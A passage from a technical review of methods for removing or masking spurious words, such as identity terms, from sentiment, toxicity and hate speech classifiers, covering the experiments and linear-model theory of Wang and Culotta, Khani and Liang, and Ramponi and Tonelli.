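A better control would be to keep the vocabulary and raise the cut-off for calling a text toxic. Suppose every test sentence contains one spurious word with a coefficient of 1. Deleting those words lowers every score by 1. Raising the cut-off from a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 has the same effect on every label, because a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The two methods differ on texts without a spurious word, where a higher cut-off would miss some toxic comments and deletion would change nothing. Wang and Culotta's test sets don't include these texts, where deletion has its real advantage.

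### Later tests of the same idea

The closest work to a replication is a workshop paper by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who used the same four datasets and word labels. They replaced the flagged words with a blank token, trained a new classifier and tested it only on minority texts. Accuracy rose as they blanked out more words, whether they ranked the words by a method like Wang and Culotta's or by their own. The experiment therefore confirms the gain on minority texts but does not measure any loss of accuracy on majority texts.

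A rise in minority accuracy is weak evidence that a method has found spurious words. In film reviews, only about a third of the words that the matching-based ranking flagged were spurious, no more than in a random list, yet minority accuracy still rose. In the toxicity data, every candidate word signals toxicity, so a blank that replaces these words and also appears in the test texts could itself become a sign of toxicity.

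Cheng and colleagues' own ranking did better. It uses two quantities in place of the treatment effect. The probability of necessity is the chance that a positive text containing the word would not be positive without it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a negative text lacking the word would become positive if someone added it. For positive words, assuming that the word never makes a text more negative, these come to

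necessity = 1 − P(positive without the word) / P(positive with it),

sufficiency = 1 − P(negative with the word) / P(negative without it).

A sentence containing both "excellent" and "marvelous" might have a 90% chance of being positive, and an 85% chance if "excellent" is removed. The treatment effect of "excellent" is then only five points and its necessity only 0.06, because "marvelous" already makes a positive label likely. Its sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.15, or 0.33, because adding the word lowers the chance of a negative label by a third. A genuine word with a small treatment effect can therefore still have moderate sufficiency.

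A second paper by Cheng and colleagues, from November 2025, used Wang and Culotta's matching as a baseline for three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on food reviews, film reviews and SST2. When the training and test texts came from different datasets, matching raised accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the average change over all 18 was a gain of about half a point. The largest change was a loss of 4.2 points, for ALBERT trained on film reviews and tested on food reviews. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, accuracy rose in six of nine comparisons, again by about half a point on average. The paper does not report results by group or explain how the baseline used the flagged words, so we can learn little about deletion from these figures.

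*Feature selection in text classification* (2023) reports that, with BERT, removing words flagged by propensity-score methods from the training data improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar test texts. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) combines selecting words with reweighting the training examples.

### Adding rewritten reviews

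Deleting spurious words removes evidence without replacing it. In December 2020, a month after the deletion paper, Wang and Culotta tried keeping the spurious words and adding training texts in which those words appear with the opposite label.

They first found likely genuine words with the rule described earlier, which looks for a nearly identical context with the opposite label. They looked up each word's antonyms in an online dictionary and kept only those whose coefficient in the original classifier had the opposite sign. They then replaced every such word in a training text with an antonym and reversed the text's label. For example, replacing "boring" with "interesting" turns the negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive one.

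"Free" happens to be common in negative book reviews, and the new sentence gives the classifier a positive example of it. Training on the original and rewritten texts together shrank the coefficient of "free" from −1.41 to −0.92 and raised that of "awesome", a genuine word, from 0.58 to 1.84.

Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on ordinary reviews and on versions that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the label. If a positive review mentions Spielberg, its edited version is negative and still mentions him. Editing therefore moves a majority review into the minority group, and vice versa. As long as people edit only genuine words, the edited test set is like the ordinary one with the group shares swapped.

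In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested deletion on similar data using spurious words that people had identified, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to an uncorrected bag-of-words logistic regression. The film data are now whole reviews, while the book data are still short texts.

| Method | Film, ordinary | Film, edited | Books, ordinary | Books, edited |
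|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting human-labelled spurious words | −1.0 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +9.8 |
| Adding automatic rewrites | −7.4 | +12.9 | −2.2 | +11.0 |
| Adding automatic rewrites, with genuine words chosen by people from the top words | −5.6 | +20.3 | −0.6 | +14.8 |
| Adding reviews rewritten by people | +0.2 | +25.4 | not tested | not tested |

The uncorrected classifier's scores differ somewhat between the two papers. On ordinary and edited film reviews, it scored 84.5% and 56.7% in the deletion experiment, and 81.6% and 61.5% in the other paper. On book reviews, it scored 85.3% and 41.2% in the deletion experiment, and 88.8% and 51.4% in the other paper. Differences of a point or two between the rows therefore don't matter much.

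Deleting the predicted words barely reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews, although it lowered majority-group accuracy by 20 points in the earlier experiment. An ordinary test set also contains minority reviews, whose gains offset part of the loss, and reviews with none of the deleted words. Whole film reviews also give the classifier more genuine sentiment words to use than single sentences do.

Adding the accuracy changes on the two test sets cancels out the group shares. Deletion changes ordinary accuracy by qG − (1 − q)L and edited accuracy by (1 − q)G − qL, which add up to G − L. Half of that sum is the change in average group accuracy. Deletion raises this average by 2.8 points on film reviews and 4.8 on book reviews, while fully automatic rewriting raises it by 2.8 and 4.4. The two methods are about equal on this measure, but rewriting raises accuracy more on edited reviews and lowers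 it more on ordinary ones.

Rewriting achieved this without human labels, whereas people had picked the words for deletion. When people also chose the genuine words for rewriting, the average gain rose to about 7 points on both datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewriting beats their other methods on edited reviews, but the scores they quote for it come from versions with human help. People wrote the new texts for film reviews and listed the genuine words for book reviews.

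Two checks in the follow-up's appendix weaken the case for automatic rewriting. Wang and Culotta repeated the experiment with an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order. With this model, automatic rewriting lowered ordinary accuracy on whole film reviews by 12 points and raised edited accuracy by less than 4. They also cut the enlarged training set back to its original size, to check that the benefit didn't come from having more data. They describe the resulting changes as minor, within 4 points, but ordinary accuracy on film reviews fell from 74.2% to 64.8%.

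### What deletion leaves in the vocabulary

On edited book reviews, the uncorrected classifier in the deletion experiment was only 41.2% accurate. This was worse than chance because the words that people had left unchanged still pointed to the old label. Deleting the words that people had labelled as spurious raised accuracy to 51.0%, which is chance level for two equally common labels. Since the labels came from people, mistakes by a word classifier can't explain why accuracy rose no further.

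Wang and colleagues deleted 118 spurious words from a vocabulary of 2,041. The annotators had looked for them among words with large coefficients, and more than 1,900 other words remained. Each of these may correlate only slightly with the label, but a text contains many of them, and together they can outweigh one or two genuine words.

The main experiment in the 2021 paper supports this explanation. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the squared coefficients, which keeps them small. Wang and colleagues set the strength of this penalty separately for genuine words, spurious words and all other words. A very strong penalty on a word forces its coefficient to zero, which amounts to deleting it. When they penalised only the spurious words, the film-review results were almost identical to those from deletion, at 83.6% against 83.5% on ordinary reviews and 63.2% against 63.3% on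 edited ones.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by penalising every word except the genuine ones, which annotators had now picked from the whole vocabulary (362 words for films and 293 for books). Accuracy on edited reviews reached 70.0% for films and 64.1% for books, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 0.2 points of the uncorrected classifier. The method shrinks the coefficients of unflagged words and lets those of genuine words grow, and either change could explain the improvement. When they varied the penalties one at a time on film reviews, the penalty on genuine words affected accuracy on edited reviews the most and the penalty on the remaining words affected it the least.

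Text length probably affects whether the gains for genuine words or the losses for other words matter more. In the rewriting experiment, Wang and Culotta summed the coefficient changes for the words in reviews that the new classifier had corrected. In whole film reviews, genuine words gained 1.89 in total and the other words lost 0.73. The loss was larger than the gain in single sentences from film reviews (a gain of 0.44 and a loss of 0.63) and in book reviews (0.29 and 0.77). Deletion directly produces only the losses, so it should work best on short texts, which Wang and Culotta used in all four of their original datasets.

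## Deleting identity terms from a toxicity classifier

In Wang and Culotta's toxicity tests, every minority text was non-toxic, so a classifier could become more accurate on that group by calling fewer texts toxic. Khani and Liang's test on Wikipedia comments would expose such a shift, because they measured accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments for each deleted word. They deleted identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They took these terms from an existing list, so they didn't need a word classifier.

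Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) compiled the list in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* because toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services also rely disproportionately on identity terms, so they often flag harmless texts that contain one and struggle to detect hateful texts that don't.

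### The experiment on Wikipedia comments

Khani and Liang kept the 17 identity terms that occurred in at least 30 toxic and 30 non-toxic comments. From a public set of 160,000 comments, they used only the 11,000 or so that contained one of these terms. Their classifier was a logistic regression on tf-idf features, which are word counts that give rarer words more weight. One version used the comments as written. For the other, they replaced all 17 terms with the same placeholder. They trained each version on only 500 labelled comments and averaged the results over 50 runs.

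| Measure | Terms kept | Terms replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Largest gap between terms, toxic comments | 70.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Largest gap between terms, non-toxic comments | 20.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Accuracy under the worst swap of terms | 74.9% | 89.0% |

The two gaps come from 34 groups, one of toxic and one of non-toxic comments for each term. A gap of 70.1 points means the classifier recognised toxic comments far more often when they contained one term than when they contained another. The last row counts a comment as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly when its identity term is replaced with any of the others. The classifier labelled about 15% of comments correctly as written but mislabelled them after at least one replacement.

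Because every comment here contained the placeholder, it could hardly become a sign of toxicity. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) made the same replacement but trained a neural network on the whole Wikipedia set, where most comments contain no identity term. That network gave the placeholder alone a toxicity score of 0.54. The score of "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, but the score of "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

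### Gains and losses for individual terms

The largest changes in Khani and Liang's experiment concerned "gay". Accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments with the word and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. To see which of these is the majority group, we need the share of comments with "gay" that are toxic. Dixon and colleagues report how often each term occurs in toxic comments and in all comments, for a similar set of Wikipedia comments of which 9.6% were toxic. The share then follows from

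toxic share for a term = 9.6% × (frequency in toxic comments) / (frequency in all comments).

| Term | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Toxic share, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

So toxic comments are the majority group for "gay", and deletion lowered accuracy on them and raised it on the harmless minority, as expected. Overall, accuracy on comments containing the word changed by 0.42 × 19 − 0.58 × 40, a loss of about 15 points. By the break-even formula, deletion would have raised accuracy on these comments only if more than 68% of them had been harmless.

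The word "gay" alone could account for the whole fall in overall accuracy. If 0.5% of the 160,000 comments contain it, that is 800 comments, or about 7% of the 11,000 in the experiment. A loss of 15 points on 7% of the comments lowers overall accuracy by 1.1 points, the same as the reported drop. The match is partly luck, because the frequencies are rounded and come from a slightly different dataset. Still, gains and losses on the other 16 terms may well have roughly cancelled out.

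For "muslim", the "minority" group is larger than the "majority" group. Comments with the word are toxic twice as often as the average comment, so a classifier trained on all comments would probably treat it as a sign of toxicity. This would mislead the classifier about the "minority", the harmless comments, which make up four in five comments with the word. This happens because toxic comments are rare, whereas the review datasets had equal numbers of each label. In Khani and Liang's experiment, the classifier was given only comments that contained an identity term, so a term signals toxicity only if its comments are toxic more often than those with the other terms.

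Deletion also lowered the average of the two groups' accuracies for "gay" by about 10 points, whereas deleting human-labelled spurious words from film and book reviews had raised this average. One likely reason for the difference is that "gay" isn't purely spurious in these comments. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". Khani and Liang found such comments among their classifier's errors, along with signs of bias among the annotators, who had labelled "username is gay" as toxic. Without the word "gay", nothing in that comment indicates the label.

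The classifier's input no longer showed which identity term a comment contained, so the 28.4-point gap that remained on toxic comments must come from the other words in the comments, or from chance, since some groups were small. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a similar effect in hate speech classifiers built on language models. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the test used the same sentences for every group, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups.

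Garg and colleagues got a different result on toxic comments. Replacing identity terms lowered the average gap between terms from 8.4 to 3.9 points on non-toxic comments but raised it from 8.2 to 11.4 points on toxic ones. They trained on far more data, tested on comments from another forum and averaged over all pairs of terms, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the largest gaps above, but the amount of training data may explain much of the difference. A classifier trained on only 500 examples has few insults to learn from and may identify toxic comments mainly by their identity terms. It would then do very badly on toxic comments whose identity term it associates with non-toxic ones, leaving a large gap that deletion can reduce.

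Garg and colleagues also examined individual errors from a related method, which trains the classifier to give similar scores when one identity term replaces another. The classifier trained this way missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that the toxicity of 27 of the 83 depended on the particular identity term, so the classifier should have been able to recognise the other 56 without it.

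### Why deleting a redundant word can hurt

The Stanford AI Lab's blog post on Khani and Liang's paper gives three reasons accuracy can fall after deletion. The genuine features may be too noisy or incomplete to determine the label, as in "username is gay". Deletion may damage genuine features along with the spurious one. Or the training data may be too limited for the classifier to learn what every genuine feature does. Khani and Liang studied the third problem by itself, in a mathematical model where the other two can't occur.

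Their model is linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a toxicity score, by adding up weighted features. They assume that the genuine features determine the true score exactly. The spurious feature is also a weighted sum of the genuine features, so it adds no information about the score.

They also assume that there are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang again assume that the algorithm picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution, because gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards it in simple models.

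In their smallest example, there are two genuine features, which we can take to be the words "idiot" and "moron". Each has a true weight of 2. The feature values measure how much more or less often than average a word occurs, so they can be negative. An identity term tends to occur with both words:

true score = 2 × idiot + 2 × moron,

identity term = idiot + α × moron.

The only training comment has a value of 1 for "idiot" and 0 for "moron". Its identity-term value is therefore 1 and its true score is 2.

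Without the identity term, the minimum-norm model gives "idiot" a coefficient of 2 and "moron" a coefficient of 0, because it has no evidence about "moron". With the term, it can split the work. If the term gets a coefficient w, then "idiot" needs 2 − w, and the sum of squares (2 − w)² + w² is smallest at w = 1. That sum is 2, compared with 4 for the model without the term. The prediction becomes

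idiot + identity term = 2 × idiot + α × moron.

The model thus has an implicit weight of α for a word that never varied in training. The correct weight is 2, so the implicit weight is off by |α − 2|. The model without the term has a weight of 0, which is off by 2. Deleting the term therefore raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4.

For example, a comment might contain only one insult, "moron", and have a true score of 2. If α is 1, the model predicts 1 with the identity term and 0 without it, because the term stands in for an insult that the model hasn't learned yet. If α is −1, meaning that the term tends to be absent where "moron" occurs, the model with the term predicts −1, so deleting the term brings the prediction closer to the true score.

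### The general condition

The same reasoning works for any number of features. The true score is θ·z and the spurious feature is β·z, where z lists the values of the genuine features and θ and β list their weights. The training examples cover some combinations of features, called the seen directions, and leave others unseen. The matrix P keeps only the seen part of a list of weights, and Q = I − P keeps only the unseen part. In the example, P keeps the weight of "idiot" and Q keeps the weight of "moron".

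To fit the training data exactly, the genuine features need coefficients Pθ − wPβ when the spurious feature has coefficient w. Minimising the sum of squares gives

w = θᵀPβ / (1 + βᵀPβ).

The numerator measures how closely the weights that determine the score align with those that determine the spurious feature, in the directions covered by the training data. The more closely they align, the more the spurious feature helps the model fit the training data with small weights.

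Both models predict perfectly in the seen directions, so all test errors come from the unseen ones. There, the model without the spurious feature has a weight error of Qθ, and the model with it has Q(θ − wβ). Let C be the covariance matrix of the genuine features in a test group, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together (assuming averages of zero). Define

u = θᵀQCQβ and v = βᵀQCQβ.

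Here u measures the agreement between θ and β in the unseen directions, counting each direction by how much it varies in the test group, and v measures how much the spurious feature itself varies there. The mean squared errors of the two models then differ by

error with the feature − error without it = w²v − 2wu.

It follows that deletion raises the error exactly when w and u have the same sign and |w| < 2|u|/v (Khani and Liang's Proposition 1). The best coefficient for the test group is u/v, and deletion sets the coefficient to zero, so deletion hurts if the coefficient learned in training was closer to u/v than zero is.

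In the example with two words, w is 1 and u/v is 2/α. The condition again gives α between 0 and 4.

Later theory covers models with a penalty on large coefficients, which need not fit the training data exactly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that the penalty that minimises error on test data resembling the training data leaves some reliance on the spurious feature. This reliance helps only while the correlation holds, for example while boats in the test photos still tend to have blue backgrounds.

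### One deletion, opposite effects on two groups

A third word shows why deletion can help one group and hurt another. Let "idiot", "moron" and "scum" each have a true weight of 2, and let

identity term = idiot + 2 × moron − 2 × scum.

The only training comment again has a value of 1 for "idiot" and 0 for the other words. The identity term gets a coefficient of 1, as before, so the model implicitly gives "moron" its correct weight of 2 but gives "scum" a weight of −2. The weight errors for "idiot", "moron" and "scum" are (0, 0, 4) with the identity term and (0, 2, 2) without it.

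| What varies in the test comments | Mean squared error with the term | Mean squared error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Only "moron" | 0 | 4 |
| Only "scum" | 16 | 4 |
| Both equally, without correlation | 16 | 8 |

Each varying word has a variance of 1 in the table. In general, the error without the term is 4 × var(moron) + 8 × cov(moron, scum) + 4 × var(scum), and the error with it is 16 × var(scum). Deletion therefore helps when

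var(moron) + 2 × cov(moron, scum) < 3 × var(scum).

Khani and Liang reverse the result when they describe this example. They write that deletion helps groups that vary a lot in the second feature (here "moron") and hurts those that vary a lot in the third (here "scum"), and the Stanford AI Lab post repeats this. Their inequality also puts the factor of 3 on the variance of the second feature instead of the third. Both appear to be mistakes, because the weights they report and Proposition 1 each lead to the result above.

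### Why balanced data give no guarantee

If the problem starts with a correlation between identity terms and the label, one remedy is to remove that correlation from the data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, until text containing the terms with the most skewed data was toxic about as often as comments in general. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on artificial test sentences with identity terms and barely changed on ordinary comments (0.960 to 0.959).

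Balancing can therefore help, but Khani and Liang prove that after balancing, the model may still use the term, and deleting the term may not reduce errors. The coefficient w depends on the other words in the training comments as well as on how often the term and the label occur together.

Suppose there are four training comments with no genuine words in common. Two are toxic and two are not, and one of each pair contains the identity term. Code both the label and the presence of the term as +1 or −1. If a comment has k genuine words, each occurring once, the formula for w becomes

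w = (sum of term × label / k) / (1 + sum of 1 / k).

When all four comments have the same number of genuine words, the numerator is zero and the model gives the term no weight. But if the toxic comment with the term has one genuine word and the others have two, the numerator is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½ and the denominator is 3.5, so w is 1/7. The short comment has more influence because fitting its label with a single genuine word requires a large coefficient on that word, and putting some weight on the term makes that coefficient smaller.

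Dixon and colleagues noticed that real toxic comments tend to be shorter, so they balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths. In this toy case, that would bring w back to zero. But real comments also share words, and other differences in their wording can have the same effect as a difference in length.

When w isn't zero, whether deletion helps depends on the unseen words. Suppose a test comment contains an insult that never occurred in training. If the identity term tends to appear with that insult, a positive w moves the score in the right direction, and deletion removes this benefit. If the term tends to be absent where the insult occurs, the same w moves the score in the wrong direction, and deletion helps.

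Deletion can lower accuracy even when different words determine the label and the identity term. The two sets of words can still occur together in the training comments, so the classifier gives the term a coefficient, and this coefficient can help if the test comments combine the unseen words in certain ways. Deletion is safe in this case if the features in the test data are uncorrelated and vary equally, but words in real comments don't behave like that. In the experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, deletion lowered overall accuracy even though the features were entirely separate.

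The Wikipedia experiment fits this part of the theory. Deleting "male" or "Chinese" changed the balance between accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments a lot, but deleting "straight" or "young" changed it little. The ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments containing a term did not predict the size of the change.

### Reliance on the remaining spurious words

Deleting only some of the spurious features can make a model rely more on the rest, as in the earlier example where a coefficient rose from 2/3 to 1. Khani and Liang's Proposition 3 gives the general rule. With two spurious features, A and B, the coefficient of A is

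w_A = (θᵀPβ_A − w_B × β_AᵀPβ_B) / (1 + β_AᵀPβ_A).

The subtracted part is what B contributes to the prediction in place of A. Deleting B removes this subtraction, so w_A increases if both coefficients were positive and the two features tend to occur together in the training data.

The consequences again differ between groups. Let "idiot", "moron" and "scum" have true weights of 2, with only "idiot" occurring in training, and let

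term A = idiot − 3 × moron,

term B = idiot − 3 × scum.

With both terms in the model, each gets a coefficient of 2/3, which implies a weight of −2 for both "moron" and "scum". After term B is deleted, term A gets a coefficient of 1, which implies weights of −3 for "moron" and 0 for "scum". The squared weight error falls from 16 to 4 for "scum", where term B was misleading, but rises from 16 to 25 for "moron", where term A is still misleading. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a similar finding by Li and colleagues, that reducing one shortcut increases dependence on others.

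The most relevant evidence on toxicity comes from *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned BERT on Wikipedia comments. It measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the model calls toxic, averaged over identity terms. Masking these terms in the training comments barely changed the rate, from 3.55% to 3.44%. Also masking words that often occur near an identity term lowered it to 1.69%. The paper concludes that these neighbouring words had served as proxies for the masked terms.

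Panda and colleagues seem to have left the identity terms in the test comments, which makes another explanation possible. On artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term, the false positive rate still varied widely between terms after masking. That couldn't happen if the same mask had replaced every term. BERT learned in its earlier training that "gay" resembles certain other words, so it may have treated "gay" as toxic because those words were toxic in the fine-tuning comments.

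Masking the neighbouring words also lowered average accuracy across the terms from 90.7% to 89.8%, even though the model raised fewer false alarms, so it must have missed more toxic comments. The neighbours of "gay" included "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also "sucks", "die" and several obscenities, which are often good evidence of toxicity.

### Recovering accuracy with unlabelled comments

If deletion hurts because the training data are too limited, more data should help, and unlabelled comments are cheap. Khani and Liang adapted robust self-training, a method that several research groups, including Liang and colleagues, had developed to protect models against small malicious changes to their inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, in linear regression, the method provides such protection without raising ordinary error. Khani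 and Liang's version has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled comments with the identity terms left in.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled comments, also with the terms left in.
3. Remove the terms from all the comments and train a new classifier on both the human and the automatic labels.

In the linear model, the new classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the old one if there are enough varied unlabelled examples. In the example with two words, it learns a weight of 2 for "idiot" and α for "moron". It no longer needs the identity term because the automatic labels contain the information that the term gave about "moron".

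But this also means that it inherits the old classifier's mistakes. In theory, self-training should restore the majority's accuracy and undo the minority's gain. Its advantage over keeping the spurious feature is that changing the feature can no longer change the prediction. The experiments agree with this only in part:

| Test set | Spurious feature kept | Deleted | Deleted, with self-training |
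|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, overall | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Digit pairs, overall | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digit pairs, minority | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Celebrity photographs, overall | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Photographs with earrings but no lipstick | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |

On the digits, self-training restored overall accuracy but erased more than two-thirds of the minority's gain, roughly as the theory predicts. On the photographs, it restored most of the lost overall accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people with earrings but no lipstick. Khani and Liang don't explain this better result. For the Wikipedia comments, they report only overall accuracy, which regained about half of what it had lost, so self-training may have erased some of the gain on harmless comments containing "gay".

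The recovery was incomplete partly because real comments violate two assumptions of the proof, a problem that more unlabelled comments can't fix. The proof assumes that the other words determine the identity term, but a writer can change "gay" to "straight" without changing the rest of the sentence, so a classifier can't always infer the deleted term. The proof also assumes that the genuine words determine the label, which is false for "That's so gay" and for comments that annotators labelled toxic because of the term alone.

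Khani and Liang may also have had too few unlabelled comments, because the proof requires more of them than there are features. They describe using 20% of the 11,000 comments for training and 80% for testing. Setting aside the 500 labelled comments would leave about 1,700 unlabelled ones for training, and a vocabulary drawn from Wikipedia comments probably has more words than that.

Another difference is that the theory measures squared error in a score, while the experiment counts wrong labels. A misjudged insult adds to the squared error of every comment that contains it, but changes a comment's label only if it moves the score across the cut-off. The error in the linear model therefore doesn't show how many comments a real classifier would mislabel.

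## Removing and masking words in hate speech models tested on other platforms

Khani and Liang trained and tested their classifiers on comments from the same site, so identity terms were about equally correlated with toxicity in the training and test data. Deleting words should help more when that correlation changes, as it may when a classifier moves to a new platform. Ramponi and Tonelli tested this in 2022 by fine-tuning BERT on hate speech data from one platform and evaluating it on three others.

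### The four platforms

They chose datasets whose compilers had not searched for posts by keyword or author, because such searches create spurious words. In an older Twitter dataset, for example, "football" and "announcer" were correlated with hate speech.

| Platform | Posts | Hateful | How the posts were sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 21,576 | 8% | From selected communities |
| Twitter | 74,491 | 5% | At random, with extra tweets likely to be abusive |
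| Gab, a network popular with the far right | about 27,000 | 7% | At random |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 10,448 | 11% | At random |

A post counts as hateful if it attacks a protected group, or attacks a person for belonging to one. Other insults count as non-hateful.

Ramponi and Tonelli also removed duplicates, including nearly 11,000 from the Twitter data. Some tweets had more than 100 copies, which could have inflated the scores of certain words or put the same text in both the training and test sets.

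### Ranking and labelling the tokens

BERT splits rare words into fragments, so the ranking covers tokens, which can be whole words or pieces such as "##ing". Each token t gets a score for its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the hateful class c:

PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c)) ].

The numerator is the probability of finding the token and the class together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. A token unrelated to the class therefore has a PMI of zero. Suppose 8% of all text is hateful, but 40% of a token's occurrences are in hateful posts. The ratio is 0.40/0.08 = 5, and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms.

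To find tokens that signal hate on several platforms, Ramponi and Tonelli set negative scores to zero, rescaled each platform's scores to between 0 and 1, took logarithms and averaged the results. "RT", which marks a retweet, ranked third on Twitter but fell out of the top ten in the average, where "white" and "black" ranked second and third. The printed formula can't be right, because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, yet the top 200 tokens all scored at least 0.33. The code may add 1 before taking the logarithm.

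PMI measures only correlation, so it can't be used to separate slurs from neutral names for the same group. Two annotators judged the top 200 tokens, with five example posts for each, whereas some later methods use a language model to propose the shortcuts. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements. The 96% agreement between Wang and Culotta's annotators would be a kappa of about 0.91 if each called a third of the words spurious. Tokens are probably harder to judge because many are fragments.

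The annotators' judgements sort the tokens into four types. "Authentic" is Ramponi and Tonelli's term for genuine.

| | Identity-related | Not identity-related |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | "muslim", "woman", "immigrants" | "people", "country", "kids" |
| Authentic | slurs and stereotyping names for a group | "kill", "idiots", "disgusting" |

Only the spurious tokens were candidates for removal or masking. The final lists contain 40 identity tokens and 82 others, 33 of which are fragments that can belong to many different words. The lists also include "genocide" and "murdered", which some readers would consider evidence of hate.

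### What removal and masking did

Ramponi and Tonelli left the test posts intact. They measured macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, and the false positive rate on non-hateful posts containing a spurious identity token. These posts are the minority group because the token points to the wrong label. The false positive rate is the share of them that the model wrongly flags as hateful, so it equals 100% minus minority accuracy.

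The table gives averages over the four tests on the training platform and the 12 on other platforms, all in per cent.

| Training data | Macro F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 | 17.4 | 64.0 | 23.6 |
| Identity tokens removed | 72.0 | 13.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Identity tokens masked | 72.3 | 9.1 | 62.0 | 11.8 |
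| Other spurious tokens removed | 72.7 | 18.0 | 63.9 | 25.6 |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8 | 16.5 | 63.9 | 23.2 |

Masking the identity tokens halved the false positive rate on other platforms and lowered macro F1 by about two points. False positives fell in all 12 cross-platform tests, and macro F1 fell in 11. False positives fell most where the change of platform had raised them most. The model trained on unchanged tweets wrongly flagged 11% of harmless posts with identity tokens on Twitter but about 40% on Gab and Stormfront. Masking reduced this to 24% on Gab and 12% on Stormfront.

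Removing words lowered macro F1 nearly as much as masking them did, but it reduced false positives only about half as much. For the model trained on Stormfront, removal raised the false positive rate on Reddit (from 17.9% to 20.1%) and on Twitter (from 5.6% to 7.3%). Ramponi and Tonelli mention only one of these increases, but their table shows both. Each result comes from three training runs, so either increase could be noise.

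A toy example shows why masking has the larger effect. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier trained on masked posts has a bias of −2 and coefficients of +1.5 for the placeholder and +1 for "disgusting". A harmless test post about Muslims scores −2, because the classifier never learned a coefficient for "muslims". If we instead remove such words from the training posts, words that often accompany them, such as "country", get larger coefficients and can cause false alarms.

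But masking can also make the classifier miss hate. "Muslims are disgusting" would score −2 + 1.5 + 1 = +0.5 if the placeholder replaced "Muslims", as in training. The test post contains the original word, so it loses the placeholder's 1.5, scores −1 and is classified as not hateful. BERT is more complicated because it has already learned associations with "muslims" from its earlier training, but it may make the same kind of error.

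The fall in macro F1 suggests that this happened. Fewer false positives alone would raise macro F1, so other errors must have become more common. These were most likely missed hateful posts, although false positives may also have increased in posts without identity tokens, which the published rate doesn't cover.

### Why identity tokens help on new platforms

Deleting a spurious word should improve accuracy on new data if the word's correlation with the label disappears there. Averaging PMI across platforms makes this improvement less likely, because it favours words that are associated with hate speech on all of them. For example, "Jews" and "black" still help a classifier detect hate speech on a new platform, even though they also cause false alarms.

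Identity tokens also help determine whether a post is hateful under the definition used here. "They are disgusting" is hate speech only if "they" refers to a protected group, so masking the group's name removes information the classifier could use. Masking reduced macro F1 most on Stormfront, by 6.1 points for the model trained on Reddit and 4.6 for the one trained on Twitter. The most predictive tokens on that forum are mostly about race and religion.

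Removing or masking the other spurious tokens was meant to help with the change of platform, but it left cross-platform macro F1 almost unchanged. The averaging may explain this too. Ramponi and Tonelli give "RT" and "Trump" as examples of tokens that may be specific to a platform or period, but neither is on the final list. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether deleting platform-specific words would help.

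They also tried a method that needs no word list, training only on the third of posts for which the model's predictions had varied most during an earlier training run. On other platforms, this lowered macro F1 by 1.1 points and raised false positives by 2.3 points.

### Lowering a word's importance instead

A classifier could keep the identity terms but learn not to treat them as evidence by themselves. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) compared this approach with removal on data from Gab and Stormfront. They took 25 group terms from the words with the largest coefficients in a bag-of-words classifier and used ten of them for Stormfront. For the removal baseline, they deleted the terms from both training and test texts.

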